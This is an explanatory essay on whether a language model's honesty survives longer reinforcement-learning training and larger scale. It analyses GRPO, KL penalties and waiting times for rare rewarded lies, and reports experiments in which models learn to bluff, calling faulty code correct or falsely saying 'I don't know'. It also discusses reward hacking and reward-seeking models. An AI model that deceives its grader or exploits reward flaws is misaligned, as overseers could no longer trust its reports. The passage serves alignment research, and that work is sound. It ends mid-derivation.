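# Will honesty that rests on training dynamics survive longer training and larger scale?

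## What it means for honesty to rest on training dynamics

A language model is a neural network that writes text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Developers first fit the network to a very large body of text. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or another model, and on some tasks it gives a misleading answer a higher score than an honest one.

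A model may still answer honestly on a task where a dishonest answer would earn more reward, because training has not moved it towards that answer. Its honesty then rests on training dynamics: which answers the model tries, how strongly each update reinforces them, and what else in training changes the same weights. Because dishonesty would still earn more reward, the model might become dishonest if training continues for longer or if it gets better at finding high-reward answers.

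### One program, eight answers

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on a set of tasks to find out when reinforcement learning produces bluffing. In one task, the model has to say whether a short Python program is correct. One example program should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression that starts at a and rises in steps of d. The right formula is a + (n − 1) × d, but the program uses n − 2 instead of n − 1.

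The model can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. For example, with a start of 1 and a step of 2, the faulty program returns 7 as the fifth term instead of 9. Running the program on that input confirms the fault. The model can also answer CORRECT, but no test can confirm that, since a program that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. A grader that rewards CORRECT will therefore reward it on every faulty program whose fault its tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov call answering CORRECT on a faulty program a bluff.

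The models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm averages the rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average. The algorithm makes answers that scored above the average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely.

In an illustrative case, the grader gives 1 point for CORRECT, 1 point for a counterexample that works and nothing for one that fails. Of eight answers to the faulty program, four are CORRECT and four are BUGGY, and three of the four counterexamples work. The average score is 7/8, or 0.875. Each bluff and each working counterexample has an advantage of 0.125. The failed counterexample has an advantage of −0.875, which brings the average advantage of the four BUGGY answers down to −0.125. This update therefore pushes the model towards bluffing, even though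 a working counterexample scores as much as a bluff, because only the counterexamples can fail.

If the reward for a working counterexample rises to 2 points and nothing else changes, the average reward rises to 1.25. The bluffs then score 0.25 below that average, and the BUGGY answers score 0.25 above it on average. The same eight answers now train the model away from bluffing and toward answering BUGGY.

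Here, the strategic gradient is the part of an update that makes a misleading answer more likely because it earns more reward. Under the first set of reward values, it makes the bluff more likely. GRPO compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt, so this gradient exists only when those rewards differ. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived the exact relationship for graders that mark each answer right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard version of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, makes an update whose size is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. With eight answers, that factor is 0.5 for an even split and about 0.33 when one answer is right. It is zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

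Unanimous groups are common. If each answer has probability p of being right, a group of G answers is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick put the overall rate at 44% for groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. People who build training tasks plan around this. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 of them for a January 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, and several asked for a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Below that, a task mostly wastes computing power. Likewise, if a model almost never tries a lie, the algorithm almost never has a chance to reinforce it, even if the lie would earn a higher reward.

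### Honesty and truthfulness

Honesty means saying what one's own information supports, while truthfulness means saying what is true. A model that reads the program, overlooks the n − 2 and answers CORRECT has made a mistake but has not lied. If a model's information indicates a fault in a program that has none, and it answers CORRECT because that answer is rewarded, it is being dishonest even though its answer is true.

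Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define both ideas formally. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual state of the world, and honest if it reports whatever the model's own picture of the world makes most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. They argue that rewarding true answers is still not enough to make a model honest. In their own code example, a human engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A model that has learned to report whether the code works gets full reward, but so does a model that has learned to predict what the engineer will say. The two give different answers only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which they encounter only after training.

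Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, offer a practical way to test whether a model's statements contradict its own information. They first put the model in a setting that gives it a reason to say something false about a fact, such as a request to write a press statement. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and count the answer as the model's belief only if it stays consistent. If the statement contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All of those models are now old, and Ren and colleagues suspect that design choices and later training explain much of the difference in honesty. Still, the result is a good reason to measure accuracy and honesty separately.

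Some definitions of deception do not require that the system literally has beliefs or goals. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines it as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth. This is enough for many purposes but not quite enough for the program example, where a rise in wrong CORRECT answers could mean that the model has started to bluff or that it has got worse at spotting bugs. To tell which, one has to look at what information the model still has. Bottman and Oblomkov did so on a logic task with the same structure, and found that the internal activity of models that had collapsed into bluffing still separated the two kinds of case.

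### A lie that would pay

If a working counterexample is worth 2 points and the model has a three-in-four chance of finding one, answering BUGGY on the faulty program earns 1.5 points on average, while answering CORRECT earns 1. A model that answers BUGGY under these rewards has incentive-based honesty, because the honest answer earns the most, so further training should reinforce that answer.

At 1 point each, BUGGY earns 0.75 on average and CORRECT still earns 1. A model that keeps answering BUGGY now earns less reward than it could, so its honesty is dynamics-based. Someone who reads only its answers can't tell the two cases apart.

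Graders with this kind of flaw are not rare. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that a good training environment must be robust against it, and that getting there takes many rounds of fixes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens whatever patterns inside a model led to rewarded behaviour. According to the post, a flawed reward therefore strengthens other motivations more than the ones developers intended. The intended motivations become less likely but can still survive, because a model can keep a pattern that scores below the maximum. One commenter under the post thought it obvious that with enough reinforcement learning a model will do whatever is rewarded. That may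 be true, but a great deal would then depend on how much training is enough.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) separate three things one might mean by saying that a system has an incentive to do something. They were concerned with systems that recommend news and other content. Suppose a developer scores such a system on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its score by predicting better, but also by driving away the users who are hard to predict, which nobody wants.

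- The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score.
- It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm can pick this up, so that with enough capacity and training the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the system actually does it.

If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender system has an incentive to drive the rest away. An algorithm trained only on the current click doesn't connect today's recommendation with tomorrow's audience, so the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compares whole systems over a longer period and copies the best ones can reveal the incentive, as Krueger and colleagues showed in simple simulations. Even then, the system may not act on it, because learning which recommendations drive people away may be too hard, or another method may raise the score more.

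The faulty program fits the same scheme. At 1 point each, the incentive to bluff is present. It is also revealed, because the eight answers include both verdicts and the algorithm can compare their scores. Early in training, a model that still answers BUGGY most of the time is not yet pursuing that incentive.

To make the incentive in this example hidden, suppose that bluffing with CORRECT earns nothing extra today, but a programmer who hears it leaves happy and returns next week with easier programs, on which the model scores well. The bluff then raises the model's later scores, but an algorithm that credits each answer only with its own score cannot detect this, however long it runs.

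The difference between hidden and revealed incentives matters a good deal for whether honesty lasts. By definition, a hidden incentive stays unlearned even with unlimited training, provided nobody changes the algorithm or the set-up. A model that has not pursued a revealed incentive may still learn to do so with more training. Krueger and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell the two cases apart from behaviour, because a system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive through limited capacity, too little training or luck. They also warn that a seemingly harmless change to the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive, even if what the system is scored on stays the same.

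### What might hold it in place

If a lie would earn a model more reward and the model does not tell it, there are three possible reasons why the strategic gradient has not trained it to lie.

Training may receive no signal in favour of lying. This happens with the happy programmer, where the benefit of the lie comes only after the algorithm has stopped counting reward. It also happens when a model never bluffs, because a group of eight honest answers contains no bluff to compare them with. But a model gives nearly every possible answer some probability, so "never" is probably too strong. If a model bluffs once in a thousand answers, about one in every 125 groups of eight will contain a bluff.

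That case is really an example of the next candidate, a slow signal. The lie turns up occasionally, earns more reward than the answers around it and becomes slightly more likely. Most updates contain no information about the lie, and those that do may contain little because the extra reward is small. The model stays honest for now, and how long that lasts depends on how quickly the lie becomes more likely.

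The signal may also be at full strength but be outweighed by something else. Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. If the reference model is honest, the penalty favors honesty. (Honesty maintained this way counts as dynamics-based if "reward" means the grader's score alone, but it could fairly be called incentive-based if the penalty is subtracted from the reward before answers are compared.) Training on other prompts can also affect honesty, because all prompts share one set of weights. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover between correct and faulty programs. It mostly helped the bluff early in training, because CORRECT is the right answer on a correct program, so there is no general reason to expect training on other prompts to favor honesty.

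### What might dislodge it

Longer training most clearly threatens honesty that lasts only because the signal against it is slow, since that signal needs only more steps to take effect. More steps alone do not affect an incentive that the algorithm cannot detect. If something else outweighs the signal, the effect of more steps depends on whether that other influence lasts as long as the signal does. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. That figure covers whole training runs and does not count reinforcement-learning steps, but Barber and Denain report that the laboratories have also been scaling up the computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

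The reward horizon is how far into the future consequences still count towards the reward for an action. If it extends to next week, the reward for CORRECT includes the happy programmer's return, an incentive that a shorter horizon safely left out. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to extend the horizon. Barber and Denain found growing interest in tasks that take many steps, and one founder they spoke to called long horizons the future direction.

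Greater capability could help or hurt honesty. A more capable model finds working counterexamples more often, which raises the reward for answering BUGGY and may make honesty more rewarding than lying. But it may be better at predicting which faults the tests will miss, and so at choosing when to bluff. It might also become reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its actions according to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that this is a natural result of scaling up reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model could infer from a description of the grader that a lie would be rewarded, and tell it on the first attempt, without first finding the lie by chance and having hundreds of small updates reinforce it.

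## Why a lie that pays can go unlearned, and for how long

When a lie gets more reward than the truth but rarely appears in training, it spreads slowly at first. To work out how slowly, suppose a model has only two possible answers to one kind of prompt, the truth and one particular lie. It lies with probability p, and the lie gets D more reward than the truth.

### The waiting time

The average reward on these prompts is the reward for the truth plus pD, so it rises with p. A language model gives every possible answer a score, and a function called a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two answers, only the difference between their scores matters, and it equals the log-odds of the lie, ln(p/(1 − p)).

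Policy-gradient algorithms, the family to which GRPO belongs, move the log-odds in proportion to how much the average reward would gain from the move. A small increase in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and each unit of p is worth D. With a learning rate of η, the average change per training step is therefore

change in log-odds = ηp(1 − p)D.

The factor p appears because the algorithm can reinforce a lie only if the model tells it. The factor 1 − p appears because the algorithm must also have a truthful answer to compare with the lie. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the same product, up to a constant, for the groups of answers in their bluffing tasks.

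Converting log-odds back into probability brings in a second factor of p(1 − p), which gives dp/dt = ηDp²(1 − p)², or about ηDp² while p is small. A rare lie is therefore learned slowly, both because it is seldom reinforced and because each reinforcement changes a small probability only slightly. With that approximation, 1/p falls by ηD at every step, so a lie that starts at probability p₀ needs about 1/(ηDp₀) steps to become common.

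If ηD = 1 and the model initially tells a lie in 0.1% of its answers, the rate takes about 990 steps to reach 10%, because 1/p has to fall from 1,000 to 10. The rate stays below 1% for the first 900 of those steps. After 500 steps it is only 0.2%, so a tester who samples 100 answers will probably not see any lies. From 10%, the full equation gives only about 27 more steps until the rate reaches 90%.

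We should therefore expect lying to stay rare for a long time and then rise suddenly, even though the reward, the learning rate and the model's abilities are the same at step 980 as at step 1. A late jump in lying is not by itself evidence that the model has acquired a new skill or motive. A steady record of honesty is also weak evidence that honesty earns more reward, because the record would look much the same if lying earned more but started out rare.

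How long the model takes to learn the lie depends heavily on the lie's starting probability, p₀. It takes about 10,000 steps at p₀ = 10⁻⁴ and about a million at 10⁻⁶. Doubling the lie's reward advantage over honesty only halves that time.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that if a model's likely answers to a prompt all earn about the same reward, the average update for that prompt is close to zero, even if that reward is low. The relevant quantity is the standard deviation of the reward, which is D√(p(1 − p)) in the two-answer case. For a simplified linear model, they showed that reinforcement learning takes a time of at least order 1/(standard deviation)², which grows like 1/p₀, as in the calculation above. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers, takes a time of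 only about the logarithm of 1/(standard deviation). In the two-answer model with η = 1, training on copies of the lie would raise its rate from 0.1% to 10% in about five steps.

They also tested whether unlucky sampling was the cause, using small classifier networks for which they could compute the average update exactly. When they rewarded a label the network had learned not to give, reinforcement learning still stalled, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning alone brought a small language model to an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Raising the learning rate did not help, nor did making the model's answers more random.

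Even a small supervised phase, with 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual steps, led to 96% of the reward that the full phase did. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, are tiny by current standards, but the underlying algebra does not depend on size. So if a few dishonest examples in the fine-tuning data raised a lie's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, they would cut the wait from a million steps to a thousand.

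### Lies too rare to sample

The equation describes the average update, but real training uses a finite sample of answers. If p is 10⁻⁶ and the model produces 8,000 answers per step, the lie appears on average once every 125 steps. Until it appears, its extra reward has no effect on the weights. The lie has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 125 steps and a 2% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

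Even fairly common lies are missing from most groups of answers. If a model lies 5% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no lie with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66% (*Where Groups Split*, 2026, works through the same case). If those truthful answers all earn the same reward, only a KL penalty can still produce an update, as *ExTra* (2026) explains. Likewise, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) points out that no version of policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

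A lie can stay rare long after it first appears, though. At p = 10⁻⁶ and ηD = 1, it would have to appear about 5,500 times just to double its rate, so slow growth is a much bigger obstacle than the wait for a first sample.

Standard GRPO shortens the time before the model learns a rewarded lie, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one answer in eight is a lie with a reward of 1, and the other seven are truthful and get 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the lie's advantage is 0.875 before the division. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.33 raises it to about 2.65 and gives each truthful answer about −0.38. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the division makes the advantage of a lone success nearly three times as large in groups of eight and up to ten times as large in groups of 64 to 128.

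Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the lead's size. If one answer in the group lies and earns 1 point while all the others tell the truth and earn 0.99, the lie still gets an advantage of 2.65. Without the division, at the same learning rate, the wait would be about three times as long for a lead of 1 and about thirty times as long for a lead of 0.1. A lie with a negligible benefit can therefore spread as fast as one with a large benefit. But if the truthful answers earn different rewards, for example because some counterexamples fail, the standard deviation reflects those differences and a small lead gives only a small advantage.

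Bay and Yearick simulated the effect on 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable log-odds of success. After 150 steps with the division, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a 99% success rate, compared with 88% without it. Replacing unanimous groups with newly sampled ones, as the DAPO algorithm does, was even faster but took 3.5 times as many samples. These techniques are all meant to help models find rare correct answers, and they will also help models find a rare lie that the grader scores as correct.

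None of this changes where training ends up. Davis and Recht show that GRPO with the division maximizes a function close to arcsin √p, while the plain algorithm maximizes p itself, and both functions are highest at p = 1.

### A ceiling that more training does not raise

Slow growth and missing samples only delay the lie. A KL penalty, which holds the model near its reference model, can stop it for good. If β is the strength of the penalty, the update in the two-answer case becomes

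change in log-odds = ηp(1 − p)[D − β × (rise in log-odds above the reference)].

At the start of training, when the model still matches the reference, the penalty has no effect. It grows as the model lies more often, and lying stops increasing when its log-odds have risen by D/β, which means the odds of lying are the reference odds multiplied by exp(D/β). The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s.

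The result depends very sharply on β. For a lie with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴ and a reward lead of 0.1:

| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate of lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.005 | about 485 million | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.05 the model stays honest however long training continues. At β = 0.01 it will eventually lie most of the time, although it may look honest for thousands of steps first. A larger lead has the same effect as a weaker penalty. If D rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while β stays at 0.05, the model again ends up lying 69% of the time.

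Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, proved a version of this for models with many strategies. Once the ratio of the reward gap to β passes a finite threshold, the best available policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to the objective itself, because maximizing average reward favors the single best outcome and a KL penalty only counteracts that tendency.

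A developer who wanted to rely on this ceiling would have to check, among other things, whether the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes an idealized GRPO that solves each round of optimization exactly, with right-or-wrong rewards. In that analysis, the exponent is 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than one half, the exponent is at least about 2/β. At β = 0.05 that is 40, which multiplies the odds by more than 10¹⁷, so the lie takes over almost completely under the same penalty that held it to 0.07%.

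If developers train to the limit and then make the current model the new reference, further training can multiply the odds of the lie by exp(D/β) again. At β = 0.05, five such rounds raise the probability of the lie from 0.01% to 69%.

Some developers use no KL penalty. The training recipe for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, omits it because the team's two graphics processors did not have enough memory to also hold a reference model. Developers can therefore remove a limit on lying for sensible reasons that have nothing to do with honesty.

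The formula also assumes that the network can represent the ideal mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, training in practice tends to concentrate the model on a few rewarded outputs instead, because a network can learn those more easily. Which outputs the model ends up favoring may then depend on what it did early in training.

### Early habits

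With two answers and no penalty, the average update always favors the lie. Failed attempts at an honest answer can change this. When every answer has its own score, each score changes at a rate of η times the answer's probability times its advantage. (With two answers, this gives the earlier equation, apart from a factor of two.) The score of a common answer can therefore rise faster than that of a rarer answer with a higher reward.

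*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) works through an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose these are the rewards for a lie, a good honest answer and a botched one, and the model starts out giving them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is then about 0.15. The lie has a larger advantage than the good honest answer, 0.85 against 0.75, but the honest answer is five times as common, so its score rises more than four times as fast. Training therefore moves the model towards honesty at first, and ordinary policy gradient then takes over 7,000 steps to move it away again.

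This is possible because the botched answers pull the average reward down, which gives the good honest answer a positive advantage even though the lie gets a higher reward. Once the honest answer dominates, the lie gains on it only if lies are at least four times as common as botched answers. But training keeps making botched answers rarer relative to lies, so that condition eventually holds. In this example, getting better at the honest task protects honesty at first but later allows the lie to gain on the honest answer.

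The research group Geodesic found the same sequence in a toy model where an honest solution works 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve the task honestly, then turns sharply towards the hack with more training steps. Mei and Osband recount the general result behind this, from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). With exact updates and a separate score for each answer, policy gradient converges to the best answer, but it can take exponentially long to leave an inferior one.

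When the lie and the truth earn the same reward, the model's early habits can decide the outcome permanently. If these are the only two answers, no update changes the balance between them. If the model also fails sometimes, both have the same positive advantage, and the more common one gets the larger increase. Suppose the model tells the truth 6% of the time, lies 4% of the time and fails otherwise, with 1 point for either success. Both successes have an advantage of 0.9, but the truth's score rises at a rate of 0.054 and the lie's at 0.036 (with η = 1). The truth becomes more common relative to the lie, which makes the next update more unequal. Geodesic proves that under exact updates the ratio of the more common answer to the less common one never stops growing.

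This is one case where longer training makes honesty more secure. It makes a dishonest habit more secure in the same way, so a lot depends on how the model behaves before reinforcement learning begins. The outcome also depends partly on chance. In Geodesic's simulations with sampled answers, runs that started with two equally likely, equally rewarded answers ended with different probabilities for each, and the results varied more with small batches and a high learning rate. When the hack received more reward, some runs learned it early, even though exact updates from the same starting point would still have produced an honest model by the end of the run.

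The tie also has to be exact. Without a KL penalty, a lie that keeps any lead, however small, eventually wins in this model. Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition and says they don't prove that language models behave this way.

### Many prompts, one set of weights

In a large network, the same weights produce the scores for every answer to every prompt. The two-answer model treats those scores as separate, which is its least reliable assumption.

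It is hard to define "the lie" because a model can phrase it in thousands of ways, each extremely improbable. Huang and colleagues group a model's answers into strategies, sets of answers that updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. On mathematics problems, they found that answers using the same solution method were much more strongly linked than answers using different methods. If lies behave similarly, the p that determines the waiting time is the combined probability of every phrasing that shares a strategy, which may be far higher than the probability of any one phrasing.

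The mathematical guarantee of a long wait is also much weaker for language models in general than in the two-answer model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least of order (reward variance)^(−1/3). In the two-answer case the variance is roughly D²p, so if a lie is a thousand times rarer, the guaranteed wait is only ten times as long, whereas the two-answer model predicts a wait a thousand times as long. The variance in the theorem is averaged over all training prompts, so the theorem guarantees almost no delay for one rare lie among many prompts with varied rewards. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, low variance did go with slow learning, which suggests that the delay is real even where the guarantee is weak.

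Training on other tasks may also affect the delay. Most developers use an optimizer called Adam, which rescales the whole update according to the size of recent ones. According to the 2023 work on vanishing gradients, this doesn't help the model learn from a prompt with a tiny signal, because other prompts still dominate the batch. But once the model has mastered those other prompts, their signals shrink too. A small signal in favor of lying could then make up a larger part of each update, and lying could begin to spread faster just as progress on everything else levels off.

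The guarantee that training eventually finds the best answer may also fail when answers share weights. Mei and Osband analyzed a modified algorithm from Osband's earlier work and showed that it escapes inferior answers quickly when every answer has its own score, but they also constructed an example with shared weights in which it gets stuck. In their experiments with a small image-classifying network, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient. Shared weights might therefore preserve some honesty that would be lost in the simple model, but we can't count on it.

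Very long runs can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the reward for lying. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models with five common recipes, one of which included a KL penalty, and accuracy eventually dropped abruptly under all five. They attribute this to training that concentrates on a single strategy until the model can no longer reach the others. The two-answer model cannot reproduce such a collapse, because its average reward never falls.

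The most important difference is that a lie can spread to the prompts where it matters without first appearing there. An update that reinforces one answer changes the log-probability of another by approximately the learning rate η times the first answer's advantage times the overlap between the two answers' gradients (the directions in weight space that make each more likely). If training rewards something similar to the lie on other prompts, the lie also becomes more likely where it matters, and the increase in its log-probability does not depend on how rare it is.

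A small push from other prompts can greatly shorten the wait. If ηD = 1, as before, and other prompts add 0.01 to the lie's log-odds at every step, a lie that starts at 0.1% reaches 10% in about 230 steps instead of 990. One that starts at 10⁻⁶ gets there in about 910 steps instead of a million.

If the outside push is −0.01, a lie with a rate below 1% becomes steadily rarer for as long as the push continues, even though the lie earns more reward. Above 1%, the lie's own reward outweighs the push, and the lie spreads. In Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing tasks, the outside push from correct programs weakened as the model settled on its answers to them.

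## When reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff

In Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments, whether a model stays honest depends largely on the ratio of the average reward for an honest answer to the reward for a bluff. The model earns b points for answering CORRECT, whether or not the program is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it earns r points when its counterexample works and nothing when it fails. If p is the share of its counterexamples that work, the honest answer to a faulty program earns pr points on average, so the ratio is pr/b.

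The same structure appears in their main task, a set of logic puzzles in a simple language called Datalog. The model gets some facts, some rules (such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2") and a goal, and has to say whether the goal follows. An answer of UNDERIVABLE earns r if the model also lists everything that does follow and a program confirms the list. An answer of DERIVABLE earns 1 with a valid proof and b without one. A developer could refuse to reward unproved claims, since a program can check both verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov reward them to imitate the situation in code while knowing the truth about every puzzle.

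In a third task, the model answers school mathematics problems and may say "I don't know", which earns a fixed reward whether or not it knows the answer. The model is dishonest if it says this when it does know.

They measure honesty as the share of faulty programs, or of underivable goals, on which the model's most likely answer is the honest verdict. A run counts as surviving if that share is at least 60% at the end, and as collapsing if it is at most 20%. The measure excludes correct programs, so a model that called every program buggy would score 100%.

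### The rule from one group of answers

Suppose GRPO samples n answers to a faulty program, of which k are bluffs and n − k are attempts at a counterexample. Each bluff earns b and each attempt earns pr on average, so the average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b)

The mix of answers changes the size of these advantages but not their sign. On average, any group that contains both kinds of answer favors the bluff if b is larger than pr and the attempt if pr is larger than b. So the simplest prediction is that honesty survives if pr/b > 1, with p measured before reinforcement learning starts.

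The abstention task fits the same rule. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Adding λ to all three rewards makes them 1 + λ, λ and 0 without changing any advantage, so r = 1 + λ and b = λ. The model should keep answering as long as λ is below p/(1 − p), which is about 2.34 for a model that is right 70% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions. In two of them, they first trained the model with rewards only for valid proofs and valid lists, which raised p.

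| Task and starting model | p | All runs collapsed at pr/b of | All runs survived at pr/b of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier Datalog, 3B model | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier Datalog, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder Datalog, 3B model | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder Datalog, after practice | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
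| Abstention, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants. But most entries in the last two columns come from a single run, and the code results include no ratios between 0.95 and 2. In two conditions, models stayed honest at ratios below 1, where bluffing was initially rewarded more than honesty.

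The rule assumes that the algorithm, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Just above r = b, that division would help honesty, because a group in which every attempt works would have nearly equal rewards and so get extra weight. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would lower the threshold on easier Datalog to about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train a model with it.

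### Practice against bluffing

Below the threshold, attempts become rarer with each update. But the updates also reinforce successful attempts over failed ones, so the model's current success rate, p_t, rises. If p_t r/b passes 1 while the model still makes attempts, the updates start to favor honesty. If the attempts run out first, the algorithm has none left to reinforce. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the rising success rate and the falling number of attempts.

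To test whether practice makes the difference, they replaced the checker with a lottery. An honest verdict receives reward r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the counterexample or list is valid. The average reward for honest verdicts is therefore the same at the start as with the checker, but the model can't increase it by getting better at producing valid counterexamples or lists.

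Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?* why a lottery cannot teach the skill. They analyzed GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes and found that training moves the model toward right answers only if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The size of the difference mainly affects how fast the model moves. When the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, as in the lottery, training does not systematically move the model toward either.

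On easier Datalog at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checker runs survived, two collapsed and two ended between the two outcomes, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

The checker runs recovered because the model got better at the puzzles, not just because it avoided hard ones. Late in the runs at 0.95, the model's attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. About 11 of those points came from improvement and about 1 from which puzzles it attempted.

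In the four runs that recovered, the success rate on fresh puzzles rose from 0.77 to 0.86–0.87, which raised p_t r/b from 0.95 to about 1.06. Their honesty started as dynamics-based and became incentive-based. In the lottery runs, honesty never earned more reward than bluffing, and by step 80 none of the nine gave the honest verdict more than 2% of the time. For this task, that is strong evidence that honesty doesn't last when only training dynamics support it.

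The abstention task showed the same pattern. With a penalty 25% above the threshold, "I don't know" earned more reward than answering at first, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy rose enough to reverse that, and it still answered 94% of held-out problems at the end. With a penalty four times the threshold, the model's accuracy did not rise enough, and it ended up saying "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training.

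Close to the threshold, luck affects how honest a model ends up. Two checker runs at a ratio of 0.93 were about equally honest and equally skilled for the first 30 steps. One ended at 76% honest, while the other fell to 7% and had risen back to 35% when training stopped.

Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation to estimate the odds and fitted its constants only to runs at other ratios. Before running harder Datalog at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded its prediction that each checker run had a 4–13% chance of surviving 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checker runs survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed. But the checker runs ended at 20%, 36% and 47%, after lows of 4–15%, and at the success rates they had reached by then, honesty earned more reward than bluffing, so they may just have needed more steps to recover.

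### The pull of correct programs

So far the rule covers only faulty programs, but updates that teach the model to answer CORRECT on correct programs also affect its verdict on faulty ones.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measures this coupling between two prompts as the inner product of the gradients of their success probabilities. A small update that helps on one prompt also helps on the other if the inner product is positive, and hurts on the other if it is negative.

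Bottman and Oblomkov apply the same idea to the verdict alone. Let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. The group of answers to that program pushes the log-odds of BUGGY by an amount proportional to

h(1 − h) × (average reward for BUGGY − average reward for CORRECT).

On a faulty program, the difference in rewards is pr − b. On a correct program it is −b, because no counterexample can work. As in the waiting-time model, only programs on which the model still gives both verdicts contribute much, because of the factor h(1 − h).

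Let W_f and W_c be the sums of h(1 − h) over the faulty and the correct programs. Let s be the effect that an update on a correct program has on the verdict for a faulty one, relative to the effect of an update on another faulty program. The total push toward BUGGY on a faulty program is then proportional to

W_f(p̃r − b) − sW_c b,

where p̃ is the success rate on faulty programs, weighted by h(1 − h). The push is positive when

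p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = sW_c/W_f.

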